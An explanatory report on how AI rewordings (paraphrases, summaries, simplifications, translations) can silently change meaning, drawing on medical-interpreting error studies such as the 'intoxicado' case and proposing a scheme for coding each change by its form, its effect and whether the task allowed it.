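# Classifying the harms of AI rewording that changes meaning unnoticed

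## What it means for a rewording to change the meaning unnoticed

People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to paraphrase paragraphs, simplify medical leaflets, polish essays, summarise reports and translate letters. The new text usually reads well, but it sometimes differs from the original in a way that would change what a reader believes or does, and a reader who has only the new text cannot easily tell. Human intermediaries made such errors long before computers did. The best-known case in medical interpreting, the work of carrying speech between a patient and a clinician who do not share a language, involved a single Spanish word. Researchers in that field have counted and graded interpreters' errors for decades.

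### The "intoxicado" case

On 22 January 1980 an ambulance brought Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old from a Cuban family, to a South Florida hospital in a coma. His family thought a fast-food hamburger he had eaten that day had made him ill, and they tried to tell the emergency doctor that he was *intoxicado*. The doctor understood "intoxicated" and treated him for a deliberate drug overdose. But Ramirez was bleeding inside his skull, and by the time anyone found this he had lost the use of his arms and legs.

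Price-Wise gives the fullest account in *An Intoxicating Error*, a book based on interviews with Ramirez, his family, and the doctors and lawyers involved. In this account, no qualified interpreter took part, because both sides believed they were communicating adequately. Ramirez's girlfriend mentioned that the couple had been arguing, and the doctor inferred from this and the word that Ramirez had taken drugs after a fight. A Spanish-speaking doctor from Bolivia then admitted him to intensive care without confirming the history. According to Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016), a blog post that draws on Price-Wise's research, Bolivians do not know the Cuban sense of the word. The post also reports the mother's recollection that she spoke to the doctor in English, blamed the hamburger, and told him there had been no alcohol or drugs. If she remembered correctly, the misunderstanding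 persisted despite her explicit denial.

The word was only one of the causes. *Intoxicado* (Zhang, 2017) reprints a passage from a 2008 article in which Price-Wise also blames a physical examination that at first pointed to an overdose. *Tool Helps Hospital Staff Improve Communications for Patients with Limited English Skills* (Clancy, 2012) also mentions the examination and adds that the family did not believe the overdose theory but hesitated to challenge a doctor.

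Accounts differ on much of the rest. In Flores (2006), *Language Barriers to Health Care in the United States*, Ramirez himself says the word to his girlfriend before collapsing, and she and her mother then repeat it to the paramedics. In Van Kempen (2007), *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication*, the mother and girlfriend speak to emergency department staff, none of whom know Spanish. In a post on the BMJ blog, a bilingual person mediates between the family and the staff. Jacobs and colleagues, quoted in *Language, Interpretation, and Translation*, also include a bilingual person, but they describe the quadriplegia as paraplegia, which affects only the legs. The reported delay before the correct diagnosis ranges from 36 hours to nearly three days. Most writers put the malpractice settlement at $71 million, but DeCamp, in *When Intoxicado ≠ Intoxicated*, gives $17 million, probably because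 two digits were switched. Translations of the word also vary. Flores gives "nauseated", while Kelly (2010), in *The value of a single word*, gives "poisoned" and cites parallel phrases such as *intoxicación por plomo*, lead poisoning. Kelly's translation fits the family's suspicion of the hamburger better.

Each of these retellings reads well, so someone who read only one would have no reason to doubt it. Yet some of the differences between them matter a good deal. For example, a hospital that used a bad interpreter needs a different remedy from one that never thought of calling an interpreter.

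### Author, intermediary and recipient

In cases like this, an author says or writes something, an intermediary puts it into other words, and a recipient acts on the result. One person can fill two of these roles. If Price-Wise is right, the emergency doctor was both intermediary and recipient, because he turned *intoxicado* into "intoxicated" himself and then treated the patient accordingly. A student who has a model polish an essay is both its author and the first recipient of the polished version, and the teacher who marks it is a later recipient.

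*Language, Interpretation, and Translation* identifies two places where an interpreted conversation can go wrong. The interpreter may misunderstand the patient, or the doctor may misunderstand the interpreter. A study of rewording covers the first kind of mistake, which can be found by comparing the original with the new version. It does not cover readers who misread an accurate summary.

Recipients can't be relied on to notice either kind of failure. *Language Barrier* (Flores, 2006) describes parents who spoke only Spanish and whose baby needed iron drops. A nurse explained the treatment in broken Spanish, a pharmacist demonstrated the dropper, and both times the parents nodded. None of them noticed anything wrong, and at home the parents gave the baby a tablespoonful, 12.5 times the prescribed dose. She recovered.

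*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human revisions of a set of essays with revisions by gpt-5-mini, an OpenAI model that worked from feedback by human experts. The study converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content near each other, and measured how far revision moved it. The model moved the essays further than the human writers did, and mostly in one common direction, even when told to make minimal edits. Embeddings also reflect style, so the distance alone cannot prove that any particular claim changed, but it does suggest that a model asked for minimal edits may still make larger ones.

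### Fluency and faithfulness

Fluency is how well a text reads in its language. Faithfulness is how closely its meaning matches the original's. Machine translation researchers have long rated the two separately, as "fluency" and "adequacy", because a translation can have either without the other.

A recipient who sees only the reworded text can judge its fluency but not whether its meaning has changed. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, point out that people reading a translation from a language they do not know can readily judge its fluency, but inadequacy affects their trust only if they later learn that the translation was wrong. They call translations that are fluent but inadequate "misleading". In one of their examples, from October 2017, Israeli police mistakenly detained a Palestinian man because of an inaccurate Facebook translation.

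Martindale and Carpuat ran a pilot survey with 89 American adults, who read five machine-translated news passages and rated their trust in each before and after seeing a human translation. Only the fourth passage differed between groups. One group got a good translation, another a clumsy one that kept more of the meaning, and another a smooth one with the wrong meaning. The researchers had predicted that the misleading passage would damage trust most, because the human translation would show readers that they had been misled. Instead, readers objected strongly to the clumsy passage and much less to the wrong one. This evidence is weak because the survey used only one passage of each kind, the clumsy passage was not very accurate either, and the readers had nothing at stake. Still, readers were fairly unconcerned about the wrong translation even after seeing the correct one, which suggests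 that people without a correct version may not be on their guard.

People tend to check a text when something in it seems wrong, such as an odd word or an ungrammatical sentence. This used to be a useful warning. Among the translations from which Martindale and Carpuat drew their passages, those that read badly were generally also less accurate. Current language models rarely write awkward sentences, even when they have changed the meaning, so readers lose that warning.

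In 2017, DeCamp came across a small instance when Google Translate and SYSTRANet both mistranslated *intoxicado* as "intoxicated". Google's page listed "poison" as an alternative in the notes beside the translation, but people who used Google's service through another program saw the same error without the alternative.

AI models that check other models' work can miss a change for a related reason. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made a single alteration to a passage, such as changing how often something happens, and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. They approved the altered passage more often when the surrounding prose had also been rewritten, even though the altered sentence was identical in both versions. Kaliutau distinguishes a passage's overall message from its commitments, meaning the exact strength, frequency and precision of its claims. A rewrite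 can keep the message but lose a commitment, and a checker that looks only at the message will approve it.

### The basic terms

Suppose a hospital's discharge letter contains the sentence "If a rash appears, stop the tablets and call the clinic." The patient asks a model to simplify the letter, and in the new version the sentence becomes "If you get a rash, call the clinic." The original letter is the *source text*, whose meaning the new version should keep. The simplified letter is a *rewording*, which is any AI output meant to express a source text in other words, whether as a paraphrase, simplification, polished draft, summary or translation.

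A *meaning change* is a difference that alters what a reader may conclude or do. The difference between "If you get a rash" and "If a rash appears" doesn't qualify, because nobody would act differently because of it. The missing instruction to stop the tablets does, because a patient may go on taking them until someone at the clinic answers the phone. Omission is one of several forms a meaning change can take.

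*Severity* is how much harm a meaning change could do if someone acted on it. The harm here could be considerable, because some drug reactions become dangerous if the patient keeps taking the drug. *Visibility* is what a person would need in order to notice the change. The patient would need the original letter, because the simplified sentence is grammatical and sounds like sensible advice, but a pharmacist might notice from training alone. Severity and visibility vary independently. If the model had written "take 500 tablets", the potential harm would be enormous, but a reader would need only common sense to notice the mistake.

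### Unfaithful and untrue

A rewording is faithful if it keeps the meaning of its source text, whether or not the source is true. The Ramirez family mistakenly believed that a hamburger had given their son food poisoning, but an excellent interpreter would still have been right to pass that explanation on to the emergency doctor.

Research on automatic summaries came to distinguish unfaithfulness to the source from falsehood. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people compare machine-written summaries with their source documents and found "hallucinated" content, meaning content unfaithful to the source, in the output of every system. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of this content was true, though most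 people had assumed it was false, and that some was useful as background. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying the regulator rejected it. This summary is both unfaithful and false. A summary that instead added an accurate remark about how often Ebola kills would be true, but still unfaithful if the article never mentioned the subject.

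*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) sets out the two tests formally. Let R be the reference text and c any single claim in the output, and let R ⊨ c mean that R supports c. Then:

- the output is unfaithful if it contains a claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold;
- the output is factually wrong if it contains a claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c (the reference contradicts it), or a claim that is checkable and false.

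The tests classify a true detail that is missing from the reference differently. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) labels sentences with such details "Out-Dependent" to distinguish them from fabrications.

Both schemes assume that the source is right. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* explicitly assumes that the document does not conflict with the facts of the world, and the formula above counts any contradiction of the reference as a factual error, even when the reference is mistaken. But real documents can be wrong. Suppose the discharge letter gives the wrong dose. A model would be faithful if it copied the error and unfaithful if it silently corrected it. A silent correction also keeps the patient from learning that the hospital made a mistake, and if the model is the one in error, nobody finds out. It would be safer to keep the letter's figure and raise the doubt separately.

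Models mostly pass on what they receive, at least in simple tasks. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) compares sentences that models wrote from factual, fictional and deliberately false data. False data lowered faithfulness scores by 0.049 points on a five-point scale according to the AI judge that the researchers trusted more, and by 0.177 points according to another.

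### Why medical interpreting is a useful model

Flores's 2006 article on language barriers reproduces part of a conversation in a Boston emergency department, where a 12-year-old boy with dizziness and a headache interpreted between his mother, who spoke no English, and a physician who spoke little Spanish. The mother said several times that her son had been *mareado*, dizzy. When the physician asked whether she meant that he looked yellow, she told her son no, he had been dizzy and *como pálido*, as if pale. The boy told the physician that he had been "like paralyzed".

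When the Spanish and the English can be compared side by side, the errors are hard to dispute. *Pálido* became "paralyzed", and the dizziness was left out of the boy's answer. A clinician can then judge what the errors might lead to. The mother had also mentioned diabetes on the father's side of the family, and *Language, Interpretation, and Translation* notes that the confusion could have led to a missed diagnosis of juvenile diabetes. Interpreting researchers have applied this method to whole consultations, counting each departure from the original words and asking which could affect the patient's care. Nobody can do the same for Willie Ramirez, because no recording of what his family told the doctor appears in any of these accounts. More than forty years later, the accounts still differ on whether there was an interpreter.

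AI rewording is in some ways easier to study than interpreting. An interpreter works live, with no time to weigh alternatives, and the words are lost unless someone records them, whereas a model's source text and output both exist in writing from the start. A doctor who speaks no Spanish cannot check the interpreter, but many people who read an AI summary could check the original and do not, because they asked for the summary to save that effort. The consequences of AI rewording can be harder to judge, however. Clinicians can say what a wrongly interpreted symptom might do to a patient, and a lawyer could do much the same for a reworded contract, but it is less obvious who should judge the harm from a polished essay or a summarised news story.

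## How studies of medical interpreters counted errors and their consequences

Researchers who study medical interpreters record a visit, transcribe it, divide the transcript into units and compare each original statement with the interpreter's version. They then assign each difference a type and judge whether it could affect the patient's care. Research teams have done these steps differently, which is a large part of why one study reports that 63% of errors could affect care and another reports 7.1%.

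### From recording to judgement

*Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters* (Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues, 2015) used four bilingual coders, who could compare the two languages directly. Pham and colleagues instead hired certified interpreters to translate the tapes into English for their 2008 study of family conferences in intensive care. According to a Pallimed blog post about that study, *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008), the hired interpreters had no other part in the research and did not know the interpreters on the tapes. Because they could replay the tapes, the study held live interpreting to something like the standard of written translation.

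The next step is to choose a unit. Nápoles and colleagues ended a unit when the speaker paused after a statement or someone else began to talk, so it could be a phrase or several paragraphs. Coders gave each unit one code, for the error that strayed furthest from the speaker's meaning if there were several, so a long answer with three mistakes counted once. In *Alterations in Medical Interpretation During Routine Primary Care*, Jackson, Nguyen and colleagues (2011) defined a unit as whatever the speaker gave the interpreter to interpret at one time, but they counted every alteration in it, so the same answer could count three times.

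Most teams sort the differences into five types, which these examples from the two studies illustrate:

- **Omission.** A doctor says that the patient has no infection, that everything else looks good, and asks about an operation on his face. The interpreter passes on only the part about the operation.
- **Addition.** A doctor asks about stomach pain, and the interpreter asks about stomach pain "or problem with the chest".
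- **Substitution.** A patient says that doctors gave her a medicine, and the interpreter reports that they changed it.
- **Editorialising.** A patient says she has never seen an eye doctor. The interpreter passes this on and then remarks that it makes no sense for someone with diabetes.
- **False fluency.** A nurse has measured a blood pressure of 100 over 60, and the interpreter, stumbling over the Spanish numbers, gives it as 100 over 610.

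False fluency means that the speaker used a wrong word, or one that doesn't exist in the language. Despite its name, it has little to do with how smoothly a text reads. It overlaps with substitution, since the false blood pressure replaces one number with another, and coders need a rule for such cases. After reading their transcripts, Nápoles and colleagues added a sixth type, in which the interpreter answers a question instead of interpreting it. Researchers still use the basic types. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted omissions, substitutions and additions to see whether AI note-taking software would copy them into medical records.

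Finally, someone with clinical training judges the possible consequences of each error. In the Nápoles study, a patient said his chest did not hurt but he felt unable to breathe. The interpreter told the doctor that the patient had chest pain. Two internists, specialists in adult medicine, rated this error moderately significant. They gave their highest rating to an error that shortened the interval between doses of a painkiller.

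### Thirteen visits to a children's clinic

*Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (Flores, Laws and colleagues, 2003) is the study that later teams most often build on. It is small, with recordings of 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a hospital outpatient clinic over seven months. Hospital interpreters attended six of the visits. The others relied on untrained, or "ad hoc", interpreters, including nurses, social workers and an 11-year-old sibling.

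The researchers found 396 errors, about 31 per visit. Omissions made up 52%, false fluency 16%, substitutions 13%, editorialising 10% and additions 8%. An error had a potential clinical consequence if it altered, or could have altered, at least one of five things:

1. the history of the present illness;
2. the past medical history;
3. tests or treatment;
4. the parent's understanding of the child's condition;
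5. plans for future visits, including referrals to specialists.

By this definition, 63% of the errors, or about 19 per visit, had a potential consequence. The share was 53% for hospital interpreters and 77% for ad hoc ones. Some were dangerous errors. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies, and one told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, into her child's ears.

But the five tests are broad. An error counted if it could affect a parent's understanding, whether or not it did, and almost any distortion of a doctor's explanation could. The tests also don't grade severity, so a muddled explanation of a harmless rash and a missing allergy question would count equally. The 63% is best read as the share of errors that involved something medically relevant, not the share that put a child in danger.

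### What agreement between coders can show

The reliability of these counts depends on how consistently coders apply the definitions. In the 2003 study, two coders first coded the same two transcripts separately and agreed poorly. After the team refined the definitions, the coders recoded the same two transcripts and agreed almost perfectly. One author coded the remaining 11.

The poor first result shows that trained, bilingual readers of the same text can disagree about what counts as an error until someone writes down rules for the hard cases. The near-perfect second result is harder to interpret because the coders had already discussed these transcripts and the team had adjusted the definitions to fit them. High agreement on a new pair of transcripts would have been better evidence that the rules worked on unfamiliar errors. One person coded the remaining transcripts, so nobody can tell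 how much a second coder's total would have differed from the published one.

Later studies also gave limited evidence of how consistently their coders judged errors. Jackson and colleagues had two internists separately judge two of the 38 visits, and the internists agreed completely. In the Nápoles study, coders who didn't know which kind of interpreter each transcript involved worked independently, then discussed their differences until they reached consensus. Discussion probably improves the final codes, but those codes don't show how often the coders initially disagreed.

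Simple percentages of agreement can also flatter the coders when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders each label 7% of errors serious, entirely at random. They will agree on about 87% of errors, because 0.07² + 0.93² ≈ 0.87. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

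For the two random coders kappa would be about zero, despite their 87%.

To avoid these problems, a team can refine its definitions on one set of transcripts and measure agreement on another, before the coders discuss their decisions. It also helps to report agreement separately for finding an error, naming its type and judging its consequence, since coders who agree that something is missing may still disagree about whether it matters.

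### Training and the rate of errors

In a much larger study published in 2012, researchers recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two biggest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts over 30 months. They found 1,884 errors, of which 18% had potential clinical consequences. The share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with untrained, ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter. By this measure, using an ad hoc interpreter was no better than having no interpreter, though only ten of the visits had no interpreter.

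The differences among professionals were larger. Interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less training, and 2% of their errors had potential consequences, compared with 12% for the less trained group. Years of experience made no significant difference. In *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of 37 studies, Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023) considered this training result more informative than comparisons of in-person, telephone and video interpreting, on which they found no consensus. But because nobody assigned interpreters to longer or shorter courses, those who completed 100 hours may have been more able or more committed to begin with. The sample was also small, with only 20 visits involving professionals.

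Clinicians, not interpreters, make some of the errors in such totals. In one study that Kwan and colleagues review, clinicians made 76% of the false fluency errors in visits with a hospital interpreter. More than half of these errors happened while the interpreter was out of the room or on the telephone, and in the rest the interpreter did not correct the clinician.

### Counting accurate speech as well

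Nápoles and colleagues coded accurate interpretation as well as errors, so they could report errors as a share of the speech they coded. They recorded 32 visits by Spanish-speaking adults to a public hospital's clinic in Northern California in 2005. Professionals interpreted in person at 5 visits and by video at 22. The other 5 visits had ad hoc interpreters, who were adult sons or daughters at 4 visits and an untrained nurse at 1.

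Of 2,944 coded units, 30% contained inaccurate interpretation. The rate was 54% with ad hoc interpreters, 25% with professionals in person and 23% with professionals on video. Patients nevertheless gave ad hoc interpreters and in-person professionals the same average rating. Much of the difference in accuracy came from omissions, which were twice as common with ad hoc interpreters, and from answering for someone else, which ad hoc interpreters did in 16% of units and professionals in about 1%. A daughter who knows her mother's symptoms can easily answer for her, and the doctor then hears the daughter's account instead of the mother's.

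Two internists then rated each of the 871 errors as insignificant or as mildly, moderately or highly significant. They judged 7.1% moderately or highly significant, and the table counts these errors as serious.

| Type of error | Number | Share rated serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 565 | 6.0% |
| Answering for patient or clinician | 115 | 8.7% |
| Substitution | 108 | 13.0% |
| False fluency | 39 | 5.1% |
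| Editorialising | 28 | 0% |
| Addition | 16 | 12.5% |

A substitution was about twice as likely to be serious as an omission. The rate for additions, 12.5%, looks similar but means little because it represents only two serious errors out of 16. Omissions were so common, however, that they still accounted for about 34 of the 62 serious errors. It therefore makes sense to look at substitutions first, but reducing the total harm also requires addressing omissions.

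The paper wrongly reports "odds ratios" of −1.25 for inaccurate interpretation by in-person professionals and −1.05 for professionals on video, each compared with ad hoc interpreters. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups and cannot be negative, so the printed numbers must be the logarithms that this kind of statistical model produces before conversion. The converted ratios are e^−1.25 ≈ 0.29 and e^−1.05 ≈ 0.35, which means the odds of an error were roughly a third as high with professionals. The raw counts support this reading, since in-person professionals had 129 inaccurate units to 389 accurate ones and ad hoc interpreters had 321 to 269, which gives an odds ratio of 0.28.

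For serious errors, the printed figure is −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.05 to 0.92. This converts to an odds ratio of 0.94, with an interval from about a third of the odds to two and a half times the odds. The paper calls the difference significant, but it isn't, because the original interval includes zero, which means no difference on a logarithmic scale.

This comparison also covers only how likely an error was to be serious once made, and ad hoc interpreters made far more errors. In the paper, 8% of errors by ad hoc interpreters were serious, compared with 7% for professionals on video and 3% for professionals in person. Given how many errors each group made, that comes to roughly five serious errors per ad hoc visit and about one per professional visit. The ad hoc figure is rough because it is based on only five visits, but patients have more reason to care about the number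 of serious errors per visit than about the percentages.

### Intensive care and routine appointments

Pham and colleagues analysed ten conferences in which intensive-care staff at two hospitals in Washington State talked with families through certified interpreters, often about whether a patient was dying. *How Effective is Communication in the ICU* (Kleinpell, 2008) reports that 322 of 583 interpreted passages (55%) contained an alteration. The rates were similar for what clinicians said (54%) and what families said (58%). In one exchange that Pallimed reproduces, a doctor described a very rapidly progressing cancer, and the interpreter told the family that it "starts gradually".

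The researchers judged more than three quarters of the alterations potentially significant, meaning they could affect the goals of the conference. Those goals included conveying medical facts, building rapport and learning what the patient would have wanted. Of the significant alterations, 93% worked against the goals and 7% helped. *Alterations in Spanish Language Interpretation During Pediatric Critical Care Family Meetings* (Sinow, Corso and colleagues, 2017) later found a very similar overall rate of alterations, 56% of interpreted utterances, in nine meetings about critically ill children.

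Jackson and colleagues deliberately chose the opposite conditions, recording 38 routine visits in which experienced, trained interpreters worked with patients and doctors who already knew each other. They excluded visits for cancer or psychiatric illness and visits where someone expected a new diagnosis or a difficult conversation. Interpreters still made 31 alterations per 100 utterances, about half of them omissions. Of those 31, 5 were clinically significant, 4 of them harmful and 1 helpful. In one helpful alteration, an interpreter told the doctor that a patient had no way to pay for eye surgery.

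Omission was also the most common type of error in the 2003 clinic study and in Nápoles's study. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* lists omissions and editorialising as the most common inaccuracies in recordings of Spanish, Hmong and Japanese interpreting. Editorialising is harder to compare across studies because teams define it differently. Flores and colleagues used the word for the interpreter's own views, but Pham and colleagues used it for any passage that combined at least two of omission, addition and substitution, so a high rate in Pham's sense would not mean that interpreters were giving their opinions.

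### Why 63%, 18% and 7.1% do not conflict

When expressed in the same terms, the studies' results are similar on one point and differ widely on another. Some of the figures below are approximations calculated from the published totals.

| Study | Visits | Errors or alterations per visit | Share judged to matter | Number per visit judged to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues, 2003 | 13 | 31 | 63% | 19 |
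| Massachusetts emergency departments, 2012 | 57 | 33 | 18% | 6 |
| Nápoles and colleagues | 32 | 27 | 7.1% | 2 |
| Pham and colleagues | 10 | 32 | 78% | 25 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 38 | 35 | 16% | 6 |

All five studies found around 30 errors per visit. This is partly coincidence, since the visits differed in length and the teams divided speech differently. The number of errors the teams judged to matter varied more, from 2 to 25 per visit.

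Much of that range comes from where each team drew the line. The 7.1% in the Nápoles study leaves out errors that the internists rated mildly significant, and the published average shows how many there were. The mean rating was 1.67 on a scale from 1 (insignificant) to 4 (highly significant). If *m*, *d* and *h* are the shares of errors rated mild, moderate and high, then

*m* + 2*d* + 3*h* = 0.67, and *d* + *h* = 0.071.

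Therefore *m* lies between 0.46 and 0.53, so the internists rated between 53% and 60% of all errors at least mildly significant. Excluding mild errors lowers the share to 7%, even though the transcripts and judges are the same. The higher figure is close to the 63% from the children's clinic, where the tests had no minimum severity.

Error rates are also confusing to compare when their denominators differ. Jackson and colleagues describe their 5% rate as an order of magnitude smaller than the 53% that Flores and colleagues found even for trained interpreters. But the 5% is a share of utterances, while the 53% is a share of errors. The abstract of Jackson's paper mistakenly gives the 5% as a share of alterations. Since 31% of utterances were altered, the share of alterations is about 16% (5 divided by 31), and the rate Flores found is roughly three times that.

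Studies of the same conversations can report different findings because they count different units. Laws, Heckscher and colleagues (2004), in *A New Method for Evaluating the Quality of Medical Interpretation*, studied 13 Spanish-speaking families at paediatric clinics. These were probably the same visits that Flores and colleagues had analysed, since the two papers share authors and the numbers match. Laws and colleagues divided the talk into segments, each a stretch of speech in one language together with any translation of it. Interpreters mistranslated or left out something substantial, or translated nothing at all, in 66.1% of the segments that needed translating. The similarity to the 63% from 2003 is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of errors, not of segments. Accuracy also fell as segments grew longer, so the length of a doctor's sentences can affect the error rate.

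Setting also matters. Jackson's and Pham's teams worked partly at the same medical centre, but a routine diabetes check leaves less room for serious misunderstanding than a conversation about withdrawing treatment. The clinic employed its own interpreters, while an agency supplied those in intensive care. The judges also looked for different things. An internist who asks whether an error could change a diagnosis will pass over a softened expression of sympathy, while a researcher interested in rapport with a grieving family will mark it. To separate the judges' influence from the effects of setting and interpreter, two teams would have to rate the same errors.

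### What small samples and "potential" consequences leave open

These studies provide less evidence than their large error counts would normally represent. The 396 errors from 2003 came from 13 conversations, and errors by one interpreter in one conversation tend to be similar. A single interpreter can also shift a result considerably. Jackson's team found an alteration rate of 56% in Mandarin, far above the other four languages, but the same interpreter had worked at all three Mandarin visits. The team therefore left Mandarin out of its comparisons between languages. Nápoles and colleagues did not record which interpreter worked at which visit, so they could not correct for the influence of individual interpreters.

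Participants also knew they were being recorded. In Jackson's study, the interpreters themselves read the consent form aloud to the patients. Some interpreters may have taken more care than usual, in which case everyday error rates are higher than the studies found.

The larger gap is between potential and actual consequences. These researchers judged transcripts and did not follow up with patients to see who took the wrong dose or missed an appointment. A doctor who hears about chest pain that the patient doesn't have may clear up the mistake with another question, or may order an unnecessary test. An error that looks trivial in a transcript may also matter a great deal to a patient with a condition that nobody mentioned during the visit.

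Evidence about actual outcomes concerns language barriers in general. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which communication problems contributed to 52.4% of adverse events among patients with limited English and 35.9% among English speakers. In one study that Kwan and colleagues review, 24.3% of patients who had no interpreter at admission or discharge were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 14.9% of those who had one both times. Three other studies in the review found no such link. Patients who get interpreters may differ from those who don't in how ill they are or which hospital treats them, and none of these comparisons links a readmission to a particular omitted or altered sentence.

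## Coding a change: its form, its effect and whether the task allowed it

The interpreting studies classify errors by whether the interpreter omitted, added or substituted words. A coder needs a second label to record how the meaning changed. At a memory clinic in southern Sweden, a clinician using a questionnaire on anxiety and depression asked an Arabic-speaking patient, "Have you lost interest in your looks?" The interpreter told the patient, "You no longer care about your looks." The patient said no. In *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?* (2022), Torkpoor, Fioretos and colleagues point out that this "no" answered the interpreter's statement, not the clinician's question, so the clinician may have misjudged how the patient felt. A coder could label the error a substitution, but that label alone wouldn't show that a question had become a statement.

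A coder can record form and effect separately, and then decide whether the change was allowed, in five steps:

1. Split the source text into single claims, keeping each claim's qualifiers with it.
2. Find the part of the rewording that corresponds to each claim, then look for anything in the rewording that matches no claim.
3. Record the form of each difference: omission, addition, substitution, editorialising or answering for the speaker.
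4. Record its effect on the claim, such as a change in certainty, quantity or cause.
5. Decide whether the task permitted the difference.

These steps combine parts of several published schemes. Their reliability as a set is unknown, so a team that adopts them should measure agreement at each step.

### Splitting the source text into claims

One sentence can hold several claims, and the qualifiers can matter as much as the subject. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) separate subject from qualifier in hospital documents by pairing each "target", such as pneumonia, with its "cue", the words that show how sure the writer is. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the target is the embolism, a clot in the lungs, and the cue is "cannot be excluded". When one cue covers two conditions, they record two pairs.

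Tiny differences between cues can matter. In the researchers' list, "ruled out" means that the patient certainly doesn't have the condition, while "rule out" means that someone still has to check. A model that reworded "rule out pneumonia" as "pneumonia ruled out" would turn a planned test into a negative result. The researchers sort cues into five levels: certainly absent, probably present, possibly present, undetermined, and named only as something to check. A coder of rewordings needs a sixth level, certainly present, for claims that lose their cue when a model rewords them.

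Du and colleagues extracted the pairs with pattern-matching software. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs and found 82% correct on average, with a kappa of 0.61. Splitting a text into claims therefore produces errors of its own, so someone should check the claims before using them to judge a model.

Certainty is only one kind of qualifier. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, which concerns AI-written hospital records, also lists other details that compression can remove, including how acute a problem is, when it happened and what provoked it. If a source text mentions chest pain on climbing stairs, a rewording that mentions only chest pain omits part of the claim.

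### Matching in both directions

Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, had crowd workers compare original sentences with simplified ones. Some came from news stories that professional editors had rewritten for readers at several levels. In the test sample from the simplest level, workers judged that 42.9% of the sentences had lost their main idea through a deletion. However, the editors had rewritten whole articles, and some of the information had only moved to a neighbouring sentence. A coder can avoid counting moved information as missing by searching the whole rewording for each claim.

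A coder needs to compare the texts in both directions, starting from the source to find omissions and from the rewording to find additions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes instructions for a model that checks AI-written clinical notes against transcripts of the visits. The model has to decide whether a note would give a clinician a meaningfully different understanding of the patient than the transcript supports. This is a good working test for a meaning change, but the instructions apply it to each thing in the note that is worded differently, so it would miss an allergy that the note leaves out.

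### Form and effect

Suppose a radiologist writes "possibly a fracture" and a model rewords it as "a fracture". The form of the change is an omission, and its effect is a stronger claim. A model could also strengthen a claim by substitution, changing "may be" to "is", or by addition, changing "a fracture" to "clearly a fracture".

Omissions can have almost any effect. Dropping "not" reverses a claim, and dropping "up to" can turn a maximum dose into a fixed one. Devaraj and colleagues give an example from a licence that let people add short passages to a list of cover texts "in the Modified Version". The simplified sentence left out those four words, so it appeared to allow the same additions to the unmodified version.

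The effect codes are:

- **Certainty:** the claim sounds more or less sure than before.
- **Quantity:** a dose, frequency, date, deadline or threshold differs.
- **Negation:** a yes becomes a no, or the reverse.
- **Scope:** the claim covers more or fewer people, cases or conditions.
- **Cause:** a link between two things appears, disappears or changes direction.
- **Who or what:** the claim now concerns a different person, drug or illness, or comes from a different speaker.
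- **Kind of utterance:** a question, instruction, plan or report becomes one of the others.

A coder also needs "none", for differences that leave the claim unchanged, and "other", for effects that nobody foresaw. For changes in certainty, the coder needs to record the direction too. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) uses "certainty distortion" for any failure to preserve the source's degree of certainty, though its title describes only an increase. In one example from Devaraj and colleagues, certainty decreased. The original reported no difference in operating time or complication rates, but the simplified version said there was not enough evidence to determine whether there was a difference. The researchers labelled this an insertion, which correctly describes its form, but the more important change is that a finding became a lack of findings.

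Several newer schemes mix labels for form with labels for effect. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) divides errors in health summaries into five classes, including "Omission Drift", which names a form, and "Epistemic Misalignment", which, judging by its name, concerns certainty and so describes an effect. A dropped "possibly" could fit either class, so two coders who saw the same change could label it differently. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes how a judge model checked 501 rephrased medical texts for invented facts, altered negation and changed clinical relations. The researchers reviewed the texts flagged for invented facts and found that some hedged statements had become confident claims. The check had no flag for certainty, so its results cannot show how often this happened. In *The Slop Paradox*, Ansari (2026) avoided this problem by measuring lost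 clinical content and lost hedging separately in 450 chest X-ray reports.

Keeping the codes separate also lets researchers calculate what share of omissions matter. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines an omission in discharge instructions as missing information that was necessary for safe and effective care. That definition counts only important omissions, so the paper's results can't be used to calculate that share.

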